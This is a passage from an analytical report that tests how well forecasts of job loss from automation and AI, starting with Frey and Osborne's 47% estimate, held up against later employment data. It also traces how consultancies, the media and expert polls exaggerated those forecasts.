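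Handel then split the list into two groups. Earlier computing had largely left ten of the occupations untouched, including truck drivers, fast-food workers, cleaners and interpreters, so any losses there would suggest an effect of robots and AI. These ten grew by 13.9%. The other 17, including programmers, ticket agents and cashiers, had already faced ordinary software, websites or offshoring, and they grew by only 2.7%. This fits Coelli and Borland's result, since older computing mostly took over routine work.

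Handel also found no sign of the break with the past that automation writers expected. The 27 occupations had grown by 8.5% between 1999 and 2009, according to a survey that covers somewhat fewer workers. He calculated that for 47% of all jobs to disappear in 20 years, the average occupation would have to lose about a quarter of its jobs every decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they had contained 9% of all jobs. Like ITIF, Handel read the 47% as a forecast of jobs lost, so his calculation counts against the popular version of the claim more than against what Frey and Osborne wrote.

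Examples of high-risk occupations can mislead, partly because job titles cover more kinds of work than they suggest. Some estimates of the threat from self-driving trucks count all 3 million people in the category "driver/sales workers and truck drivers". Only 1.7 million of them drive heavy trucks, and some of those drive cement mixers around town rather than hauling freight on motorways.

Handel's article also covers radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, thought the outlook for their jobs over the next five to ten years was quite negative. The number of American radiologists treating patients rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019, but their share of all doctors fell from 4.4% in 2014 to just under 4.3% in 2019. These figures include only the first three years of the period Hinton was forecasting.

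### From 2019 to 2024

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the most recent test. It compared employment in 2019 and 2024 for occupations in each of Frey and Osborne's three risk bands. That period includes the pandemic and the first two years of ChatGPT.

| Risk band | Occupations | Average change in employment | Occupations that shrank | Average change in wages |
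|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | 21 | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | 11 | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | 8 | +22% |

These averages deserve less weight than those from 2013 to 2018 because they cover only 70 occupations, which employ about 8% of American workers. The occupations come from a Microsoft study by Tomlinson and colleagues, who examined 200,000 conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and scored occupations by how well it could help with their work. They listed the 40 highest-scoring occupations, such as historians, and the 40 lowest-scoring, such as pile-driver operators. Broady and colleagues could match 70 of these 80 to Frey and Osborne's scores. The comparison therefore leaves out every occupation in the middle.

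The averages also count every occupation equally. Prosthodontists, a small dental specialty that grew by 55%, count as much as customer service representatives, of whom there were about 3 million. A single small occupation can therefore change a whole band's average. The number of people working as models rose by 131%, and the average for the other 35 high-risk occupations is about −6%, the same as for the moderate band. I would not read anything into the order of those two bands. The better result for low-risk occupations is more believable because it agrees with the earlier studies, though half of those occupations also shrank.

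The wage figures do not suggest that automation pushed pay down in the high-risk band. Broady and colleagues offer several explanations, for example that the people who stayed in shrinking occupations were more experienced, or that employers had to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and a 124% rise in the pay of models again raises the high-risk average.

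Broady and colleagues also compared the two ends of Microsoft's list, this time adding up the jobs so that large occupations count for more. Employment rose by 4%, from 8.3 million to 8.6 million, in the 38 occupations where AI was most applicable, many of them in writing, sales, programming and customer service. It fell by 1.3% in the 35 where AI was least applicable, mostly manual work. Wages rose by 22% in the first group and 25% in the second. (The two groups total 73 occupations, although the comparison by risk band has 70.)

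The employment data do not establish that AI created jobs in the exposed occupations. In 2020, manual occupations lost 9.5% of their jobs and exposed occupations lost 4.2%, probably because many exposed jobs could be done from home. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so data from most of the period cannot show the effects of generative AI. Employment in the exposed occupations peaked in 2023 and dipped slightly in 2024. Broady and colleagues say that their results do not show what caused these changes, and that scores of this kind are better at showing which jobs will change than which will disappear.

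### Hits and misses

Some occupations appear in both Handel's article and the Chicago study, so they can be followed through two periods. Only the earlier figures include the self-employed, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change, 2008 to 2018 | Change, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −50.9% | −51% |
| Counter and rental clerks | 0.97 | −2.7% | −3% |
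| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | +0.8% | +28% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | −0.3% | −8% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 0.61 | −20.5% | +3% |
| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | +30.4% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32.0% | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +49.4% | −9% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | 0.07 | −28.3% | −6% |

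Telemarketing is the best-known correct forecast. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers one of the highest risk scores, and employment in the occupation has roughly halved twice. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed the earlier fall mostly to "do not call" registers and caller ID. Telemarketing had also lost 37% of its jobs between 1999 and 2009, so extending that trend would have predicted a decline too. Similarly, the number of computer programmers fell by 41% between 2008 and 2018, which the Bureau attributes more to offshoring than to automation.

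The forecast for personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with everyday tasks, was the most clearly wrong. Frey and Osborne put them at high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. Changes to the government's occupation codes are unlikely to explain the growth, because the big revisions came in 2010 and 2019. Some of it may come from self-employed carers joining agencies, since the figures cover only employees. Coelli and Borland do not say how much of the growth, if any, this explains.

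The forecasts were wrong in both directions. Journalists had a low risk score, but the occupation lost more than a quarter of its jobs between 2008 and 2018, as readers and advertisers moved to the internet. The number of interpreters grew by half during a decade in which machine translation improved enormously, then began to fall, a reversal that a single score for "a decade or two" cannot capture.

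### Do headcounts show who lost a job?

All these tests count how many people work in an occupation. Frank, Ahn and Moro think this is the wrong thing to count, because an occupation can grow while many of the people in it lose their jobs. For example, a firm might dismiss staff who cannot use a new system and hire a larger number who can.

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used records from every US state's unemployment insurance office from 2010 to 2020. For each occupation group, state and month, they divided the number of people receiving unemployment benefit by the combined number of recipients and people in work. This measure was only weakly related to the occupation's share of employment. Among computing and mathematical workers in Nebraska, for example, the two rose together.

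Frey and Osborne's scores accounted for 0.1% of the variation in this measure. Scores from Arntz and colleagues, whose study put only 9% of jobs at high risk, accounted for 10.7%, more than any other single set. A model that combined a dozen sets of scores accounted for 29.8%, and it improved predictions even after Frank and colleagues allowed for education, skills, season and state. They take this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but they do not claim to have shown causation.

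The data are too coarse to settle the matter, even though the 0.1% figure looks damaging. State benefit records sort claimants into broad groups, such as all sales workers, so the test can't show the differences between detailed occupations that Frey and Osborne's scores were meant to capture. The scores might still correctly distinguish the risk to telemarketers from the risk to other sales staff. The records also leave out people who find a new job straight away and those who never claim.

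### The years that remain

On a generous reading, Frey and Osborne's estimate has until 2033 to come true. Coelli and Borland's data stop after five years and the Chicago data after eleven, so these tests arguably came early. Technology may yet reach jobs that have so far kept growing.

This defence does not cover the paper's first wave of automation, in which Frey and Osborne expected transport and office support jobs to go relatively soon. Their forecast looks reasonable for office jobs, since routine office and sales work barely grew between 2013 and 2018, and the number of switchboard operators fell by 47% between 2019 and 2024. It does not look reasonable for transport. The number of heavy truck drivers rose by 9% between 2008 and 2018, and the number of industrial truck and tractor operators, a government category that includes forklift drivers, rose by 28% between 2019 and 2024. Experts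 at the workshop had labelled these operators as automatable themselves, so the error came from them and not from the algorithm.

Ten years after their original paper, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023) whether their estimate had been too low. They describe the 47% as the share of jobs "exposed" to advances in machine learning and robotics. By 2023 AI could write essays and computer code, so they concluded that the limits they had set for creative and social work had moved. In *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (2023), a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Frey adds that generative AI will make many jobs easier for people with lower skills.

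They still rejected estimates based on counting automatable tasks because, as they had argued in 2018, employers rearrange work to suit machines. Their new example is lamplighters, whose occupation disappeared without anyone building a robot to climb lampposts. This is a good argument against treating 9% or 14% as an upper limit, but it does not help to decide which of today's occupations will disappear.

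Frey and Osborne cite fashion models, a high-risk occupation, as a sign that the 2013 scores had anticipated generative AI, since companies now generate digital models in large numbers. American employment of human models more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, according to the Chicago study.

They also made a new prediction that many occupations without face-to-face contact, such as telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators, will "vanish", but they gave no date. The number of customer service representatives, the closest match to call centre operators in the American figures, was 7% lower in 2024 than in 2019.

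## How an academic estimate became dated predictions of job loss

Frey and Osborne set no firm deadline and did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. By the end of 2015, consultancies, think tanks and trade magazines had published versions of their figure that added a deadline, an estimate of job losses, or both. The easiest version to trace is from CBRE, a commercial property company that also advises firms on their offices, because it gave its source in a footnote.

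### From "high risk" to "no longer exist"

CBRE's *Fast Forward 2030* (2014) is mainly about office buildings. Genesis, a Chinese property developer, commissioned it. CBRE's consultants reviewed over 200 articles, interviewed more than 70 executives, academics, designers and futurists, and ran focus groups with 150 young office workers. In a passage on artificial intelligence, they wrote that experts expected "50% of occupations in corporations today" to be gone by 2025.

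The footnote to that sentence cites MIT Technology Review's *Report Suggests Nearly Half of U.S. Jobs Are Vulnerable to Computerization* (2013), a short news article about Frey and Osborne's paper. Most readers would assume that the experts were the people CBRE had interviewed, because the sentence begins with a remark about the interviews. In the article's text, the journalist wrote that 45% of American jobs were "at high risk of being taken by computers" within two decades. (Frey and Osborne's paper was not yet online, which may explain why the figure is not 47%.) But under the headline, the magazine wrote that 45% of occupations "will be automated".

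In November 2014, CBRE (2014) and Genesis issued a press release that left out "in corporations" and added that "vast swathes of middle management will simply disappear". Journalists mostly followed the press release. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that nearly half of occupations would be redundant by 2025, and HR Grapevine's *Robots to cause redundancy in 50% of jobs in 11 years* (2014) changed "occupations" back to "jobs".

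The figure later appeared in the *Literature Review* of the National Assessment Governing Board, the US government body that oversees national school tests. The review attributes it to "business leaders and strategists". The same paragraph cites a prediction by "policy analysts" that up to 47% of US jobs could be automated between 2017 and 2037. That is almost certainly the Oxford figure again, so readers may mistake one estimate for agreement between two groups of forecasters.

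| Where the claim appears | Share | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's paper | 47% of US jobs | potentially automatable | "perhaps a decade or two" |
| MIT Technology Review, text | 45% of US jobs | at high risk | within two decades |
| MIT Technology Review, under the headline | 45% of US occupations | will be automated | within 20 years |
| CBRE, executive summary | 50% of occupations in corporations | will no longer exist | by 2025 |
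| CBRE, main text | half of occupations in corporations | will not exist | in 2030 |
| CBRE, press release | 50% of occupations | will no longer exist | by 2025 |
| HR Grapevine, headline | 50% of jobs | redundancy | in 11 years |
| National Assessment Governing Board | 50% of the occupations of 2014 | will no longer exist | in 2025 |

CBRE did not explain the 2025 date. Twenty years from 2013 is 2033, and the article CBRE cited gives no earlier date. The main text of the CBRE report gives 2030 and cites the same article, so 2025 may be a slip.

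The magazine changed "jobs" to "occupations", which alters the size of the claim. Occupations vary widely in size, so half of them may hold far more or far less than half of all jobs. CBRE also left out the country. Frey and Osborne had studied the United States, whereas Genesis had asked for a study focused on China and the rest of Asia.

The words "in corporations" also mattered, because CBRE expected much of the growth in new jobs to come from freelancers. An occupation could therefore disappear from corporations but continue outside them. Without those words, the prediction would mean that the occupation disappeared altogether.

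CBRE's consultants included an important qualification, writing twice that losing occupations "does not necessarily mean losing jobs – just changing what people do". One of their interviewees, the head of an efficiency unit in Hong Kong, expected technology to replace many of the functions of middle managers and was "frantically looking for other jobs for these people". In the press release, a Genesis executive partly kept the qualification by saying that "jobs will evolve", but the HR Grapevine headline left it out.

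The prediction for 2025 was wrong by a wide margin. CBRE never listed the occupations it meant, so nobody can check them individually. But Handel found that even steep decline is rare, and telemarketing still exists after shrinking by roughly half twice.

The version of the prediction dated 2030 has four years left. In *Creating Resilience*, a recent outlook, CBRE forecasts that US employment will grow by 0.5% a year until 2030 and that the mix of jobs will change more than their number. This is close to the caveat it gave in 2014 and far from the headline figure.

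### Gartner's one job in three

Peter Sondergaard, Gartner's head of research, told the firm's conference in Orlando in October 2014 that one job in three would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines by 2025". Gartner cited no source for the figure and published no calculation that would let anyone check it.

Taken as a net loss, this was far off, since American employers would have had to shed about 4.4 million jobs a year and employment grew instead. But "converted" could mean at least three things:

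- The job disappears and nothing replaces it.
- A machine takes over the job and the worker finds another one.
- The worker stays and does the job differently, with software doing part of it.

Gartner's statements support more than one of these readings. Sondergaard said in the same talk that digital businesses "require less labor", which suggests job losses. Channel Daily News reported that Daryl Plummer, another senior Gartner analyst, described a near future in which people and machines would be co-workers, which best fits the last reading.

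Four months later, in Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015), Sondergaard said there was "a high likelihood" that a third of knowledge-worker jobs would disappear by 2025, though he expected new ones to appear. He was now talking only about people who work mainly with information, but he said their jobs would "disappear" rather than just convert.

This version is easier to test, although Gartner did not define knowledge workers. American managers, professionals and technicians are a reasonable stand-in, and their number grew strongly from 2013 to 2018 in Coelli and Borland's data. In the Chicago study, the occupations where AI is most applicable employed more people in 2024 than in 2019. Some knowledge jobs certainly disappeared, but there is no sign that a third of them did.

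The co-worker reading is harder to refute. Nearly 80% of American companies now use AI, according to CBRE, but close to 90% report little effect on their business so far. Neither figure measures how many jobs software has "converted", and Gartner never proposed a way to count them.

Gartner left the one-in-three claim out of its formal publications. In the press release on Sondergaard's talk, Gartner (2014) predicted that by 2018 digital businesses would need 50% fewer "business process workers" (people who handle routine administrative work) and would increase digital jobs by 500%. The same two figures appear in the first of the firm's top ten predictions for 2015, which compares digital businesses with "traditional models" of business. Employment statistics can't settle this prediction, because a digital bank could employ half as many clerks as a traditional one of the same size while the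 total number of clerks stayed the same. They do rule out a halving across the economy, since routine office and sales employment in the United States barely changed between 2013 and 2018.

Gartner did show some of its evidence for the top ten. One American media company had introduced smart machines in a customer service function and cut the staff from 76 to 32 in three months, while the average time to resolve a problem fell from 18.2 minutes to 4.5. Gartner had documented similar cases in other industries. These cases show that one department can make large savings, but they don't show how many others would do the same, and firms that tried and failed are less likely to become case studies.

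In the same document, Gartner advised clients to treat predictions with longer time horizons as less likely to come true. None of the top ten predictions went beyond 2020. By that rule, the statement about 2025 deserved less confidence than any of them, but it got more attention. Gartner also wrote that "Smart machines will not replace humans", explaining that people still need to steer.

Gartner later forecast that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs and create 2.3 million by 2020, the National Assessment Governing Board reports. Horses for Sources, a competing analyst firm, called the shift to net job gains a "complete 180-degree flip". That is a little unfair, because a third of jobs could in principle be converted while total employment grows. But the sizes of the two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because the newer one predicts 1.8 million losses over about three years, while the original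 implies 4.4 million a year in the United States alone. Nobody can check the newer forecast either, because official statistics do not record whether AI eliminated or created a job.

### The Oxford scores in Europe, Britain and Australia

Other organisations reused Frey and Osborne's scores more carefully. They matched each American occupation to its nearest equivalent in another country's statistics, gave that equivalent the same probability of automation, and added up the local workers. This takes days instead of months and produces a figure for domestic readers.

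It also assumes that an occupation is equally automatable everywhere. A bookkeeper in Bulgaria gets the same score as one in Ohio, even if their work is very different. National figures can therefore differ only because countries have different mixes of occupations or because analysts matched the occupational categories differently.

Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, published an early estimate for Europe in July 2014. Its *Chart of the Week* (2014) estimated that 54% of jobs in the European Union were at risk, with national figures from the mid-40s to well over 60%. The figures were lower in the richer northern countries than on the periphery. Bruegel's longer explanation, *The computerisation of European jobs*, preserves most of the Oxford paper's caution. It quotes the phrase about an "unspecified number of years", says that predictions are "fickle", and points out that the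 estimate covers jobs as currently defined, although workers whose tasks change will do other things. Bruegel's own horizon was "the next decade or two", so 2024 to 2034.

Rising employment doesn't refute an exposure estimate, but comparing employment growth across countries is a rough test of the national ranking. In the 21 countries that the OECD followed from 2012 to 2019, many of them European, employment grew no more slowly where more jobs were at risk. The OECD used its own risk estimates rather than Bruegel's, and a few years of recovery from a financial crisis may hide a slow effect. Even so, a government that had used the national percentages to predict job losses would have been misled.

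In Britain, the consultancy Deloitte worked with Frey and Osborne. Its *Agiletown*, published in November 2014, put 35% of British jobs and 30% of London jobs at high risk over the next two decades. A later Deloitte press release put the British figure at 11.0 million of 30.7 million jobs, including about three quarters of those in transport and storage. The London newspaper City A.M. turned a similar total into the headline *10.8m jobs set to be replaced by robots*.

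Deloitte also predicted that new jobs would outnumber the ones lost. That has been right so far, since British employment has risen by more than 3 million since 2014, but a simple forecast that employment would keep rising would have been right too.

A year later, Deloitte's *From Brawn to Brains* compared the scores with changes in British employment from 2001 to 2015. Occupations with high scores had lost more than 800,000 jobs, while those with lower scores had gained nearly 3.5 million. Secretaries, typists, bank clerks and checkout staff were among the biggest losers. Deloitte concluded that the estimates of risk were "being borne out in the employment data".

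But almost all of the period that test covers came before the forecast, so a match shows that the scores fit an existing trend. Much of that trend was the decline of routine work, which economists already expected.

Deloitte also went from reporting a correlation to claiming a cause. In the foreword, it wrote that technology has "potentially contributed" to the losses, but two pages later it wrote that automation "has created approximately four times as many jobs as it has lost". The four occupations that grew most were care workers, teaching assistants, nurses and secondary school teachers. An ageing population and public spending are more likely explanations for that growth than automation.

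The table of growing occupations gives secondary school teachers a 1% probability of automation and primary and nursery teachers 56%, the same as teaching assistants. There is no obvious reason why teaching seven-year-olds would be so much easier to automate than teaching fourteen-year-olds, which suggests that some British and American occupations were matched incorrectly.

### Three deadlines for Australia

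The Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a think tank funded by its member organisations, published *Australia’s future workforce?* in June 2015. Researchers at NICTA, a technology research centre, had applied the Oxford approach to Australia and found that almost 40% of jobs, nearly 5 million, had a high probability of being replaced by computers. Another 18.4% had a medium probability.

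The deadline is "10 to 15 years" in the chief executive's foreword, "a decade or two" at the start of the executive summary, and "the next few decades" in the summary of the NICTA chapter. The media release, CEDA's *More than five million Aussie jobs gone in 10 to 15 years* (2015), used the shortest of the three and rounded the 5 million up. Its text refers to "a moderate to high likelihood", but the figure is too low for that description, because jobs with a medium or high probability together came to about 58%.

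Other organisations then repeated the number. IZA World of Labor's *40% of Australian jobs could vanish by 2030* attached a date to it. The Foundation for Young Australians also reported that 40% of jobs were at high risk, and the World Economic Forum's *Is the threat of robots taking jobs being overstated?* (2015) traces that figure back through CEDA to Frey and Osborne. The IZA, Foundation and CEDA figures for Australia therefore all came from one set of American scores.

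A government study from the same year shows how much the estimate depends on the matching. Edmonds and Bradley (2015), in *Mechanical boon*, also used the Oxford scores and arrived at 44%. They added that the susceptible share of Australian jobs had been falling for years as machines replaced the more automatable ones. This suggests that a high score is less a sign of sudden change than of a gradual one that the labour market had already been absorbing.

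Borland and Coelli (2017), in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs?*, looked for signs of such a break and found none. The total amount of work in Australia had not fallen since computers arrived, and workers were not changing jobs or occupations faster than before. Borland and Coelli had also written a chapter of CEDA's report, on how computers had reduced the demand for routine work. The Business Council of Australia's *Will technology destroy jobs?* also calls the 40% estimates overblown, but the council represents large employers, who have reasons to play down job losses.

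CEDA's shortest deadline was 2025 to 2030, a period that has already begun. A loss of 5 million jobs would be hard to overlook, but DEWR, the Australian government's employment department, recently found "some modest slowing in employment growth" in some occupations highly exposed to AI, and explicitly did not treat this as proof of large job losses. The NICTA researchers did not try to predict which new jobs would appear, so a fair reading of their work allows for both 5 million automated jobs and record employment, a combination that CEDA's headline mostly rules out.

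### McKinsey's count of activities

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, did not use Frey and Osborne's Oxford scores. Their paper had, however, quoted a McKinsey estimate that algorithms could substitute for about 140 million knowledge workers worldwide, as New Atlas noted.

Between 2015 and 2017 the institute broke down some 800 occupations into about 2,000 activities, such as greeting customers or collecting data. It judged which activities existing technology could perform, then used the time people spend on each to calculate how much of their work was automatable. It estimated that existing technology could automate about half of all paid activity. Under 5% of occupations consisted entirely of automatable activities, but in most occupations at least 30% of activities were automatable.

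These results are less contradictory than they sound. If a bookkeeper spends 60% of the day on automatable activities, the Oxford method counts the whole job or none of it, while McKinsey's counts 60% of a job. McKinsey's method therefore suggests that many jobs will change and few occupations will vanish. This has held up much better than CBRE's prediction, although the 30% threshold doesn't show how many people a firm will need afterwards. By 2018 the choice between the two approaches had become a subject of debate, and the European Liberal Forum's *Work 4.0* (2018), a review of automation studies, argues that both jobs and tasks matter.

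McKinsey's estimate is hard to score for a different reason. The half refers to the share of activities that technology could automate at the time, and no statistical office measures the share that firms have automated. McKinsey expected firms to automate half of the activities by about 2055, give or take 20 years. It later estimated that automation might displace between almost nothing and 30% of working hours by 2030, with 15% as the midpoint. McKinsey was honest to give such a wide range, but almost any outcome in 2030 will fall inside it. Its method described how automation happens better than a borrowed score did, but it did not produce a figure that anyone could have checked by now.

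### Short formats and surprising numbers

All these organisations had reasons to want attention. Gartner sells advice to IT managers, and Sondergaard was speaking to more than 8,500 IT managers and other technology leaders. Computerworld described the prediction as "Gartner being provocative", which it said was typical of the company at its main American conference. Gartner selected its published predictions partly for "audience appeal" and wanted them to "compel readers to action". CBRE sells advice on workplaces, and the consultants said they had concentrated on the most surprising findings. CEDA launched its report with events in six places, and its chief executive used the figure to argue for more public money for innovation and retraining.

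People could make these mistakes in good faith. A consultant who believes that clients are ignoring a real change may choose the number most likely to get their attention. Organisations with little to sell made the same mistakes. The Oxford Martin School announced the original study under the title *Half of jobs to be lost to computerisation?* (2013), although the first sentence says only that jobs "could be susceptible". The line about occupations that "will be automated" came from a technology magazine.

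In each of these cases, the text lost qualifications when somebody shortened it. CEDA's media release gives a likelihood in its first sentence but not in its headline, and CBRE's remark about occupations and jobs comes a paragraph after the prediction it qualifies. A headline has room for a number, a date and a verb, and "disappear" fits more easily than "belong to occupations that specialists consider potentially automatable".

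Most of the errors made the claim larger, earlier or more certain, though a few weakened it, like the 45% in MIT Technology Review. Carelessness alone wouldn't explain this imbalance, which probably arose because editors and conference organisers pick the stronger wording when they have a choice. Someone who finds an alarming figure in a press release can therefore expect the original to be milder, and should look for it before planning around the date.

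## Polls of experts and employers

Some organisations that published forecasts around 2014 polled people who seemed well placed to know, such as internet specialists, personnel directors, economists and AI researchers, instead of reusing the Oxford scores. A poll like this needs no model of the labour market, but its organisers have to decide whom to invite, what to ask and how to turn hundreds of answers into one figure.

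### How a poll becomes a forecast

A poll's results can depend on who is invited. Walsh examined an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom about when machines would match people at most professions. Of its 170 respondents, the largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI authors. Walsh suspected that the conference-goers expected such machines sooner than other researchers did. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found a similar pattern when they polled attendees at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at the HLAI conference, on human-level AI, gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences.

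The wording of a question can matter even more. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer gave a 50% chance within 45 years. When they asked another group about every occupation instead of every task, which is nearly the same question, the answer was 122 years.

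Pollsters also combine answers in different ways. Some count votes, some average probabilities, and some multiply an expected percentage change by the number of workers.

The share of people who predict an event in a yes-or-no poll is not the probability that it will happen. If a thousand people each think an event has a 49% chance of happening, all of them will say no, and at 51% all of them will say yes. A near-even split could therefore come from people who are all unsure or from two camps that are both certain.

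### Internet specialists on jobs in 2025

The Pew Research Center and Elon University ran their poll between late November 2013 and mid-January 2014. Pew's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) reports that they invited more than 12,000 people, including known internet commentators and subscribers to specialist mailing lists, and that 1,896 answered whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Of those, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

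The respondents had volunteered, so Pew Research Center called the exercise a "canvassing" and warned that the percentages describe only the people who answered. About 84% were based in North America. When asked about their main interest in the internet, 19% described themselves as research scientists, 7% as futurists or consultants and 33% as "other". None of the published categories covers economics or employment. Even a random sample of this size would have had a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, too wide to show that the "no" side had a majority.

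The 52% who answered "no" for 2025 gave different reasons. Some thought that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed. Others thought that a decade was too short for robots to spread far beyond factories, or that laws and social resistance would slow them down. These reasons lead to different forecasts for 2035. John Markoff, a technology reporter at the New York Times, complained that the poll did not offer the answer he believed in, "too hard to predict".

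Judged by total employment, the 52% were right, since more Americans had jobs in 2025 than in 2014 and unemployment was lower. The figures show no sign of the "masses of people who are effectively unemployable" that many in the other group had expected.

But the question was about the jobs AI and robots displaced or created, not total employment, and official statistics do not record which jobs those were. Gartner's forecast of jobs lost and gained has the same problem. The share of Americans with a job barely moved, which is compatible with either a small net loss to machines or a small net gain.

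The question also did not name a country or define displacement. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, answered that AI would displace jobs if that meant getting rid of dull and unpleasant work. He expected a shorter working week and about the same number of jobs, adjusted for population. No evidence supports the 48%, but the question was vague enough that someone could go on defending their forecast for a long time.

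### What the internet specialists agreed on

The two camps mostly agreed that AI and robots would be part of daily life by 2025, especially in transport, health care, customer service and the home. Pew Research Center drew these themes from written answers and did not publish how many people mentioned each one, so only individual predictions can be scored.

The best predictions were about conversation. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, expected Google search to become more like a dialogue. Judith Donath of Harvard thought people would often be unable to tell whether they were chatting with a person or a program, and would stop caring. Both predictions looked premature until ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

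Many respondents expected self-driving cars to be a normal sight by 2025, and one business school professor thought they would not come into use at all. Driverless cars have come into use, but most cars still have a human driver. Fortune reported in November 2026 ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...") that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, and that California had just barred them from freeways.

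The respondents' forecasts were least accurate when they inferred an occupation's future directly from what a machine could do. Stowe Boyd, an analyst at the research firm GigaOM, wrote that driverless vehicles would mean the "immediate end" of taxi and truck drivers, and cited Frey and Osborne for the claim that robots could affect up to half of all jobs. He also expected robots to deliver pizzas, and doctors to look at X-rays only when several AI systems disagreed. The number of American heavy truck drivers was still growing in 2018, as was the number of radiologists in 2019.

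### Employers on jobs in 2020

Employers at least know their own hiring plans. The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, surveyed 371 companies in the first half of 2015 for *The Future of Jobs* (2016). The companies together had more than 13 million employees, and nearly half of the respondents were heads of human resources. The survey covered nine industries across 13 countries, including the United States, China and India, and two regional groups, in South-East Asia and the Gulf.

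The companies estimated the percentage change in employment for each type of work by 2020. The Forum multiplied each percentage by the number of people doing that work in the economies covered. This gave a forecast of 7.1 million jobs lost and 2 million gained, a net loss of 5.1 million.

| Type of work | Workers | Expected change | Jobs by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | 96.9m | −4.91% | −4,759,000 |
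| Manufacturing and production | 98.7m | −1.63% | −1,609,000 |
| Construction and extraction | 53.4m | −0.93% | −497,000 |
| Business and financial operations | 70.3m | +0.70% | +492,000 |
| Management | 42.8m | +0.97% | +416,000 |
| Computer and mathematical | 12.6m | +3.21% | +405,000 |

The report labels the percentages "compound growth rate", which usually means a rate per year. The job figures match the percentages only if each percentage is the change over all five years. A fall of 4.91% a year would have eliminated more than 21 million office jobs.

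The forecast net loss of 5.1 million jobs also leaves out China's 770 million workers, for whom the Forum had no comparable data. The loss is less than half a percent of the roughly 1.08 billion workers in the other economies surveyed. The total covers only 12 of the 19 types of work. The seven missing types, which include farming, hospitality, transport, health care and personal care, employ slightly more than half of the workers. Large multinationals employ few carers, so they could say little about care work, one of the fields most likely to grow.

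The World Economic Forum titled its 2016 press release *Five Million Jobs by 2020*, but the report's preface described "a modestly positive outlook for employment across most industries". Both were based on the same survey answers. The average forecasts by industry were mostly positive, but the expected losses were in office and factory work, which employs far more people than computing or engineering. IZA World of Labor's *Five million jobs will be lost to machines by 2020, warns WEF* then attributed the whole loss to technology. But the companies had named geopolitical instability as by far the biggest threat to jobs. They expected a moderate loss from AI and a small gain from robots and driverless transport.

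The fairest year for checking the forecast is 2019, because the pandemic distorts 2020. Between 2014 and 2019, employment rose by 11.2 million in the United States and by 2.1 million in Britain. Leaving out the first year, which came before the forecast, would not change the result. Together, these two countries gained more jobs than the 5.1 million the Forum expected all 15 economies to lose. As with the 2014 canvass, a defender could reply that the 5.1 million was only the effect of "disruptive labour market changes" and that other growth hid it, but then nobody could check the forecast.

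The companies predicted more accurately which jobs would suffer. As they expected, clerical work stagnated or shrank, while managerial and professional work grew. But the number of American production workers and machine operators also grew. The Forum's statement that customer service roles "will become obsolete" was wrong for the United States, which still had millions of them in 2024.

Health care employers expected roughly stable employment, partly because of telemedicine, although the Forum noted that many industry observers expected substantial growth. The observers were closer than the employers, at least for care work, which grew quickly in the United States. The Forum has continued to publish such surveys, including one in 2025.

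### Economists on the past

In February 2014 the Initiative on Global Markets (2014), a University of Chicago research centre since renamed the Kent Clark Center, put two statements to its panel of prominent American economists. The first was that automation "has not historically reduced employment in the United States". According to the centre's *Robots* page, 34 of the 42 who answered agreed, three were uncertain, four had no opinion, and only Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley disagreed.

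The statement is about the past, so the vote was not a forecast. But the Washington Examiner's *Economists* opened its report on the vote with a forecast, "Robots aren't coming for our jobs". Several panellists had been more careful. David Autor wrote that automation reduces employment temporarily but not in the long run, and Robert Shimer wrote that some workers had lost their jobs even though total employment had not fallen.

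Anyone who treated the vote as a forecast would have been right about total employment. This is the naive forecast again, based on two centuries of data instead of a few years. It doesn't cover individual occupations, and it would fail in the first decade that differed from the past.

The second statement was that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated. Fifteen economists agreed, 9 disagreed and 13 were uncertain. The Washington Examiner put agreement at one third, and a World Economic Forum article (2016) put it at 43%. Both figures are correct and come from the same poll. The lower one is a share of all 45 panel members. The higher one leaves out those without an opinion and gives more weight to economists who said they were more confident.

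### AI researchers on dates

Grace and colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Unlike the 2014 canvass, this survey collected probabilities and years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The published year for each ability is when the average curve reaches 50%.

The respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at these activities by the following years:

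- translating languages: 2024
- writing high-school essays: 2026
- driving a truck: 2027
- working in retail: 2031
- writing a bestselling book: 2049
- working as a surgeon: 2053

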